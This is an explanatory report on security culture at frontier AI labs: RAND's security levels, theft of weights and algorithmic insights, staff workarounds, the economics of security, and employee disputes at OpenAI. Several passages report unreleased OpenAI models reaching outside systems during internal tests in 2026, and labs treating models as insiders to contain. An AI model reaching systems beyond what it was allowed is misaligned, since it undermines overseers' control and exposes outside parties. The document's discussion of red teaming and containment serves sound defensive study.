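# Security culture at AI labs: research speed, security practice and red teams with insider access

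## What an AI lab protects, and who decides how

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A frontier lab has to protect its work from thieves, foreign intelligence services and dishonest staff, and since 2026 it has also had to guard against what its models may do while researchers test them. Nearly every protection slows someone down. A researcher waits for permission to open a file, or does without a tool that a competitor's researchers use freely. These delays matter because the labs are racing one another. Security culture is how staff and leaders treat security in daily work, especially when it slows them down.

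### Weights and insights

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, which is almost the whole expense. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief can also remove the safety training that the lab added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

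Algorithmic insights are the knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, applies the term to new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight improves every model he trains afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

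Code and credentials matter mostly for what an attacker can learn or reach with them. Code holds many of the insights in working form, and it can show an attacker how the lab's systems fit together. Many technology companies keep most of their code in a monorepo, a single store that most engineers can read. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that identify staff to the lab's systems. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit credentials left exposed.

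A lab can guard its weights in one place, partly because they are so large. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte out of a building at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, long enough for somebody to notice. Most staff also don't need the file itself, because they can query the model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. RAND therefore expects even a modestly protected lab to keep weights on servers and off laptops, though Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers' laptops still held them.

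Insights are hard to protect this way. The researchers who improve a method and the engineers who use it all have to know it, so copies end up in documents, chat messages, hard drives and people's heads. Thiergart said an important secret may be "just a couple lines of code". Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easily a lab can defend it. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each project's information to named staff, but researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects.

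### RAND's five levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, grades a lab by which attackers it can stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
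| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

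Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL1 a lab does little more than use ordinary commercial security products properly. At SL2 it also stores weights only on servers, gets outside reviews and trains staff regularly. At SL3 it assumes the attacker may already be inside, either as an insider (anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems or offices, including contractors) or by posing as one, so it lets fewer people reach the weights and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. At SL4 it no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it uses physical devices to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5 it stores all weights except those in production use on a network with no outside connection.

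RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5. RAND also defines SL5 more weakly than the other levels. A lab at SL3 can "likely" stop the attackers listed for that level, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the lab can stop the attackers listed for SL5.

These levels rest on the judgement of experts, 32 of whom RAND interviewed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. A level is therefore not a guarantee of security.

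 A level describes how well a lab has prepared, and against whom.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same security levels to insights, and a lab may reasonably choose a different level for insights than for its other assets. They expect the two lowest levels to burden staff very little. The constraints become noticeable at the third level, and at the fourth and fifth they change how the whole organisation works.

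### Who can stop a run or a release

The security team protects accounts, devices and networks, and responds to break-ins. It can usually refuse someone access or forbid a tool. Research leaders decide which experiments run and on how many chips, and product leaders decide what ships and when. The head of security normally has to persuade one of these leaders, or the chief executive, to delay a training run or a release. RAND lists a security team "empowered" to keep to its position when the rest of the company disagrees, but only among the requirements for SL4.

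Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on each covered model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Leadership may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The board can reverse the decision. The policy did not name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a news report of April 2025, so readers could not tell from it whether the head of security was one of them.

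The board works through a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the company's head of security and its chief scientist were among the experts involved. That September it became an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Release is a late point to intervene against theft, though, because a model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

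Formal limits on training became prominent in 2026. In August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) covered the pause and the company's plan to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave a second reason for concern, which was early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack skills.

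A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The Chinese financial journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) summarised the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the chief scientist, and the head of safety (the Chinese term can also mean security). Each of them can veto the run. A second person must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Senior leaders also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them.

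Someone with a veto, unlike an adviser, can stop a run without first winning an argument. If the Chinese term does cover the head of security, that is a large change in the job. Outside law has so far shaped what OpenAI publishes on these matters. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Other labs have their own rules, and a written power to delay may go unused for years at any of them.

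### Measuring speed and culture

Research velocity is how quickly a lab gets from an idea to a tested result or a released model. OpenAI uses a similar measure in its Preparedness Framework, where one sign of dangerous self-improvement is a new model generation arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks. Outsiders can easily observe the time between generations, but it depends on chips, talent and how much of the work AI does, as well as on security. To isolate how much security slows research, a lab would do better to log the hours between proposing an experiment and getting its result, and count how many were spent waiting for access or approval.

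Security culture is harder to define, and RAND does not formally do so, but some of its SL2 requirements suggest ways to measure it. RAND asks management to promote a security mindset and to run drills that identify staff who do not follow the rules. A lab could record what share of employees fall for a fake phishing message and what share report it. It could also record how many exceptions to the rules managers grant, how long known weaknesses stay open, and how often a leader has delayed a launch because of one. Launch delays are probably the most informative measure, because they show a leader putting security ahead of something else the lab wanted. Two labs with identical controls may differ widely on all these measures if staff at one routinely work around the controls to save time.

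### What red teams test

A red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation's own defences to find weaknesses. In AI, the term covers quite different jobs. Often it means testing whether a model can be coaxed into giving help that it should refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. OpenAI lists this kind of red teaming among its checks on safeguards, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can steal the model.

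Security specialists more often use "red teaming" to mean a simulated attack on the company's systems from outside. The testers start with no access and try to get in over the internet, with a deceptive email or by entering the building. RAND expects outside reviews of a lab's security at SL2 and above. Its SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

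Red teaming with insider access, the main concern here, closes that gap. The testers start with what an employee has, perhaps a laptop, an account and the right to read code, and find out how far they can get. RAND includes this testing at SL3, with an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design. The tests also simulate an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. They bear on culture because the broad permissions that let researchers move quickly are the ones a dishonest colleague would use. Thiergart argued that labs should treat AI models as a new type of insider. Some labs have gone further and admitted embedded assessors, outside evaluators with almost as much access as an employee.

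### Where the evidence comes from

Every kind of evidence on these questions is biased or incomplete. Economic arguments explain why a lab might neglect security but don't show that it has. Employees who speak publicly have often left unhappy, while those who stay have jobs and shares to protect. Companies write their policies, and most of their incident reports, with customers and regulators in mind. Court cases cover only people who were caught, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Informed outsiders see more but cannot always share their evidence, as with Thiergart's personal estimate in 2025 that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. Testers with insider access come closest to direct observation, though the lab usually helps decide what they examine and may publish.

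## Why security slows research, and why competition favours speed

### What controls cost a researcher

Most AI research is trial and error. Researchers test an idea, look at the result and change the idea, and a lab's speed depends on how quickly they can repeat that cycle. Security most obviously slows the cycle by making researchers wait. A researcher may need approval before she runs an experiment or installs a tool, and an automatic alarm may lock her workspace until somebody confirms that she did nothing wrong. A day's delay to one result also delays every experiment that depends on it.

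Strict security rules prevent some experiments altogether. If the data from an experiment could reveal a lot about a model's weights, the lab may refuse to let the data leave a protected system. This most affects interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, because it relies on data about the activity inside the model.

Compartmentalisation slows research in less visible ways. A researcher has fewer colleagues to consult and can't read other teams' results, so she may spend a week on an approach that another team tried unsuccessfully last year. This lost time is harder for a lab to log than the hours she spends waiting for permission, because there is no record of the conversations that could have prevented it.

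Labs also lose time when they restrict their newest models, which researchers use to write code and run experiments, and they lose more as the models improve. After its models reached outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. That month OpenAI (2026) said it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Labs rarely say publicly that security has slowed them down, though OpenAI had a reason to stress its sacrifices so soon after an embarrassing incident.

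### When staff stop complying

Staff can avoid these burdens by ignoring the rules. Researchers at University College London have studied why people do this, starting with interviews of 17 employees at two large companies. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) found that employees weigh the effort of following a rule against the benefit they expect for themselves and the company. Each employee has, in effect, a limited amount of effort to give to security, and starts working around the rules once it is used up.

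According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the effort of following security rules adds up across tasks, and perceived effort matters more than actual effort. A rule can therefore fail because of other rules. Staff who have to change their passwords every month for no good reason have less patience left when their lab asks them to encrypt a file. Beautement and his colleagues recommended that companies manage this budget of effort as carefully as a financial one.

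*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews at an energy company to show what employees do when security rules demand more effort than they are willing to make. Half of the employees shared passwords with colleagues who lacked the right permissions, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". Slightly more than half had moved sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives. Some managers considered password sharing normal for people who had just joined a project.

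The researchers then surveyed 1,256 employees. In one scenario, a group with a deadline had to share restricted files, but some members couldn't open them, and arranging access took about a week. The most popular solution, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone in the group. The people who chose it knew it was risky and rated the severity of the breach four out of five. They explained in their comments that they saw missing the deadline as a certain and serious harm, and a leak as only a possibility.

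People who work around a rule often still care about security. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a multinational energy company to describe employees who replace an unworkable official measure with one of their own. For example, some staff deleted the files on their USB drives after use, unaware that deleted files can often be recovered.

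None of this evidence comes from an AI lab. Lab researchers may tolerate more inconvenience than energy workers, since many of them think their models could be dangerous. But they face tight deadlines and are much better at building workarounds.

### How organisations drift

The compliance budget explains one person's choices. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, tried to explain how an organisation becomes unsafe when nobody in it intends to take a large risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company fails financially, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

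Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, which the safety researcher David Woods calls "faster/better/cheaper pressure", according to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021). Staff also look for easier ways to do the job so that they aren't overworked. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort, so over the years the work moves closer to the point where it becomes unsafe.

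This movement is hard to see because a dangerous operation usually has several independent defences, and skipping one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about added equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, berths and crew schedules. Each was trying to save money or time in their own department, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would probably have caused an accident later.

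The same pattern could occur at a lab. An engineer might keep an old permission in case she needs it again. A manager might grant an exception so a launch can go ahead. A team might leave a service poorly protected because they believe only trusted staff can reach it. Each of these is probably harmless on its own.

Unlike a ferry company whose ship capsizes, a lab may not know that anything has gone wrong. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never discover the theft or correct the weaknesses that allowed it. Thieves also search deliberately for a combination of weaknesses they can exploit, whereas in a ferry accident the weaknesses combine by chance.

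Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for a better "safety culture" could solve the problem permanently, since they work only while they continue to counter the pressure to save money. He also doubted wider safety margins, because people adapt and use up the extra margin. He preferred to show people where safe operation ends and let them practise working near that limit. A red team with insider access does something similar when it shows a lab what someone can reach from an ordinary account.

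His account explains accidents afterwards better than it predicts them. It can't be used to calculate how fast an organisation is drifting or how close it is to an accident. But it is a reason to distrust a lab's argument that a control must be unnecessary because nothing happened when people skipped it.

### Who pays and who benefits

So far the pressure for speed has come from inside the lab. Economists have a further argument, about the lab's relations with everyone else. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. The argument has four premises:

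1. The lab pays the whole cost of a security control, mostly in researchers' time.
2. Other people bear much of the harm from a theft, for instance the victims of attacks carried out with the stolen model.
3. Rivals who skip the control gain time on the lab.
4. The lab decides according to its own gains and losses.

If all four premises hold, the lab will invest less in security than would be best for society as a whole. The last premise is the most doubtful, since the people who run labs may care about strangers. But they also answer to investors, and a lab that cares much more than its rivals may fall behind them.

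In a hypothetical example, a security control takes up 3% of the time of 1,000 researchers, each of whom costs the lab $1 million a year, so the control costs $30 million a year. It cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the lab $400 million and other people $2 billion.

| Invented figures, per year | The lab alone | Everyone, including the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
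| Expected saving from a chance 5 points lower | $20 million | $120 million |
| Cost of the control | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net result | $10 million worse off | $90 million better off |

The lab declines the control because it would spend $30 million to save $20 million. It will adopt the control once its own loss from a theft exceeds $600 million, because 5% of $600 million is $30 million, the cost of the control. A law could raise the lab's loss above that threshold by making it pay slightly more than a tenth of other people's losses.

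The decision also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. A manager who thinks the control cuts the risk from 4% to 2% will pay for it only if a theft would cost the lab more than $1.5 billion. If she has never seen a theft, she may find the lower figures easier to believe.

Competition adds to the cost of a security control. Suppose slower research also loses the lab $10 million a year in sales to faster rivals. The control is then worthwhile only if a theft would cost the lab itself more than $800 million. A rule that bound every lab would remove this added cost, because no rival could get ahead by skipping the control. Each lab would still leave harm to outsiders out of its calculation.

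Real controls can take up far more than 3% of researchers' time. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He said that a company willing to pay this would be at a disadvantage against companies that weren't. Even spending a tenth of its budget on security would be a large handicap for a lab in a close race.

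Labs can also leave security work to one another. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of bugs in free software that the whole industry uses. The lab that fixes such a bug pays for the work, and its rivals benefit without paying.

### The case for locking down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to whole countries. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, as Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that labs might build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by about 2027. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expected it to lead quickly to far more capable systems and a decisive military advantage, and he thought the labs were protecting it about as well as a typical startup protects its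 software.

He worried most about the theft of algorithmic insights, which he argued could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He thought a stolen GPT-4 would do China little lasting good. By his account, thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and staff discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

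Aschenbrenner thought a lab could improve its security quickly by copying secretive trading firms. He estimated that only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough, so a lab could vet and isolate them. To stop the most capable states, he wanted much more, including data centres with no outside connection, offices built for classified work and approval from several people before anyone could run code. He believed labs could do this only with the government's help.

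He had two replies to the complaint that such measures would slow research. He conceded that a 10% slowdown might harm one lab in competition with the others, but argued that the United States would be better off if every lab accepted it, because a country gains more of an edge from secret progress at 90% of full speed than from faster progress that rivals steal at once. He also thought the government would eventually force a security crackdown, and that labs that had prepared gradually would lose much less time than those starting from nothing.

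The comparison of 90% with zero oversimplifies by assuming that everything leaks without the controls and nothing leaks with them. Suppose instead that half of a lab's discoveries leak without controls, so that it keeps 50 out of every 100 to itself. If a control cuts its output to 90 discoveries, the lab keeps more to itself only if fewer than 40 of them leak, a leak rate below about 44%. That doesn't sound hard to achieve, and Aschenbrenner's conclusion may well hold. But it depends on how much leakage a given control prevents, and he gave no measurement of that.

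### Objections

Theft harms the lab as well as other people, so labs have a reason to protect themselves. A lead over rivals may be worth billions, in which case the lab in the invented example would adopt the control without outside pressure. Ladish thought a lab's own interests might lead it to reach SL3, and some labs to reach SL4, but not SL5.

A lab has the weakest commercial reason to defend itself against some of the attackers who could do the most damage. Someone who sells a stolen model to competitors hurts the lab's business, but an intelligence agency may use the model quietly and never take a customer from the lab, even if it does great harm elsewhere.

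Another objection is that good security saves time later. AI Frontiers argues similarly that a lab which waits for a breach may find it too late to build proper defences. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this some support. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, and in August many other workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems.

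A complete two-week stop would lose a lab about as much research time as the hypothetical 3% control would take up in fifteen months. OpenAI's pause was only partial, though the delays to other work lasted longer. On those rough figures, a control that prevents one such stop every year or so saves at least as much research time as it uses. If stops happen only once in ten years, the lab needs some other reason to adopt the control.

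A lab would lose the benefits of openness by locking down. AI Frontiers warns that strict security could put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's models reached in July 2026. He said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business is sharing models, so he had an interest in saying this, but secrecy does mean losing ideas.

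Aschenbrenner's own historical example shows how secrecy can slow research. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how much graphite absorbs neutrons, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. The German bomb project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. Secrecy helped the Americans by leaving a German error uncorrected, but a lab that hides its teams' results from one another may leave its own errors uncorrected in the same way.

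Secrecy can also hamper safety research. Much of this work consists of testing the most capable model available, and each person given access adds another way the model could be stolen. A lab has some choice about who bears the delay. OpenAI, for example, said it was moving safety work and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended, to its new secure systems first.

Aschenbrenner replied that security protects safety research by protecting a lab's lead. He argued that a lab with a lead of a year or two could stop for six months to solve a safety problem, while a lead of a month or two would leave too little time for such caution. This argument holds only if the leading lab would use its lead that way. Competition makes a lab reluctant to give up 3% of its researchers' time for security, and may also make it reluctant to give up six months for safety.

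### What has changed since 2024

The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in June 2026, but it is hard to say whether he was right. States seldom reveal what they have stolen. If a Chinese lab catches up, it may have stolen an insight, found it independently or trained its own model on an American model's answers.

His policy also depended on the frontier staying well protected and well ahead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a 2026 review, agrees that the most capable models remain proprietary, but marks him down on the grounds that the case for treating weights as state secrets requires a broader claim. If models that anyone can download are only a little less capable, a thief gains less by stealing the best one, and a lab gains less by slowing down to protect it.

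Some labs' basic security appears to have improved. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind placed itself at the lowest level of its own security scale. In August 2025, AI Frontiers quoted Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 had "been aligned with RAND SL2", which is still far below the level Aschenbrenner wanted.

A larger change is that labs now have to contain their own models. When containment fails, part of the harm falls immediately on the lab, which has to stop work, investigate and explain the failure publicly. The externality argument is therefore weaker for controls that contain models than for controls that only stop spies. Many controls do both, so a lab has a self-interested reason to adopt some protection against theft too.

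AI may also reduce the human work that security requires. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* criticises RAND and Aschenbrenner for paying too little attention to how much powerful models will help labs by the time theft matters most. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expected models to do most security work soon. In November it announced plans for another security sprint, a short period of concentrated work on finding and fixing weaknesses. Researchers from the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Attackers can use capable models too, so this help may leave a lab no safer than before, but it could still reduce the hours researchers lose to security.

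## What lab employees say about speed and security

At the energy companies that the University College London researchers studied, managers set security rules and staff found ways around them. Employees of frontier labs have mostly complained instead that they asked for stricter security and their managers put the schedule first. Most of these employees spoke anonymously and most worked at OpenAI, so it matters how many people made each claim and how the company replied.

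### Warnings since before ChatGPT

The earliest complaints appear in a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that they took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn sensitive details of OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

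The complaints were about code, research documents and the tools OpenAI uses to test models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, attributes the complaint about testing tools to three people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply to that complaint.

| Complaint | People behind it | OpenAI's reply |
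|---|---|---|
| Most code sat in one monorepo, so anyone with access to code could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work | Five | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the monorepo contains neither all the code nor the model weights |
| Much of the research documentation sat on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a determined person could find crucial information | Five | The company has restricted access to sensitive work (one of the five agrees) |
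| Changes that researchers made to internal testing tools did not always get regular security reviews | Three | Internal tools now get regular reviews |

Both sides could be right on every row, because the complaints are mostly about the past and the replies are mostly about the present. But the reply about the monorepo doesn't address the staff's main worry, which was about algorithmic insights rather than weights. A monorepo can also hold most of a company's code without holding all of it.

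Reuters' sources also said that AI agents had made the problem more urgent. An intruder might once have given up on finding anything useful in the dense, complicated monorepo, but an agent can now search it for them. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron reached the monorepo through an employee's account in less than 72 hours and stopped without reading the source code. This supports the employees' claim that outsiders could get in, but doesn't show how much of value a thief would have found.

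Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, is one of the few critics to give his name. He wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. This is the economic argument for neglecting security, but the passage Reuters quoted is his opinion about the motives of AI leaders in general and doesn't describe any particular decision he saw them make.

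Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". In the reply Reuters quoted, she did not dispute that staff had warned the leadership. Reuters' sources accepted that more controls would slow the work.

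### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to two people familiar with the incident cited in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public, Fortune (2024) reported. Employees then complained that the company was doing too little to protect sensitive data, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*.

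Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, was the best-known of the staff who complained. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its weights or algorithmic secrets. He said that he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. When the company dismissed him in spring 2024, he said, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

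The stated reason for the dismissal was a leak. Aschenbrenner said this referred to a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined.

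Both sides agree that he raised concerns, but they disagree about whether he lost his job because of them. Their dates are also hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had dealt with the breach before he arrived, it can't be the incident that prompted him to go to the board, so either there was another incident or someone's account is wrong.

### The emails about testing

The evidence for a later dispute is firmer, because *New York Times* reporters saw the messages. Some months before OpenAI's models reached outside systems in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to judge their capabilities or to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t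 doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026). The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

This is the most direct example in the testimony of a choice between speed and security. Like the energy workers who emailed restricted files to meet a deadline, the executives seem to have worried more about a delay they knew would happen than about an accident that might. The reason they gave was the release date, though one could also defend their decision on safety grounds, since testing is itself a safety measure and a lab that delays its tests learns later what its model can do.

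ifeng's Chinese-language account of the article (2026) gives more of what the employees said. Staff had also asked whether the software that OpenAI uses to manage its everyday security had weaknesses of its own, and reporters saw those messages too. The two employees said that each time someone raised a problem, the company either ignored it or acted too slowly.

Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If that is right, the head of security was one of the people deciding, so the problem wasn't simply that product managers overruled the security team.

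Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes every report or concern about security seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

### How OpenAI received reports from outsiders

How a company treats outsiders who report weaknesses is also evidence about its culture, and in this case the outsiders gave their names. Hacktron's researchers said in July 2026 that they had told OpenAI about a way into its systems, and that the company at first objected to their methods. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was sad they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the problem, according to the newspaper, which saw the message. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said they felt OpenAI was simply angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and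 OpenAI paid them $6,500.

Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, had a less heated experience. In September his team reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations to someone who had already broken into their device. The report sat in OpenAI's reward programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the team $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw. He said that a company with security at its core would have a more mature process.

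Pusateri said that OpenAI acts immediately on weaknesses that outside researchers report, and thanked Hacktron for its findings. Wardle's story conflicts with that statement, although in it engineers acted fast once the report reached them. Two cases are a small sample for a company that presumably receives a great many reports, and researchers who feel underpaid have a grievance that may affect their accounts. Stuckey's message is harder to discount, because it shows how the person responsible for security first reacted to bad news about it.

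### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. They say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports the same reason from OpenAI.

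The three give different accounts of their dismissals. Balesni, who had helped investigate the July incident, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the incident. He said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

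Wang said she was told that she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. If her account is true, it is a small example of the weakness that other employees had complained about for years, and the company's failure to remove her access contributed to the breach for which it dismissed her.

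OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also wrote that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, that the three had made in a letter to its safety leaders.

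An employee can raise a legitimate concern and also break a rule, so both accounts may be partly true. Showing that OpenAI was punishing criticism would require knowing whether it had let other people off for the same conduct, and nobody outside the company has that information. In both this dispute and Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information, and the employees had been talking to outside researchers. Any lab that takes theft seriously needs rules against sharing secrets, but staff who see colleagues lose their jobs under such rules, with little explanation, may decide it is safer to report nothing. The three said this was already happening among their former colleagues.

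Some employees were afraid to speak openly even before the dismissals. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Several OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the group, quoted in NZ Herald. After the July incident, however, one OpenAI employee wrote publicly that he was "shaken up a bit" and hoped the company would do much better, The Decoder reported.

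### Other labs

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, interviewed insiders at several labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in a study coordinated with the State Department. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that they had heard of staff working on laptops in a nearby Starbucks, and of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. To protect their sources, they refused to say which lab had which problem.

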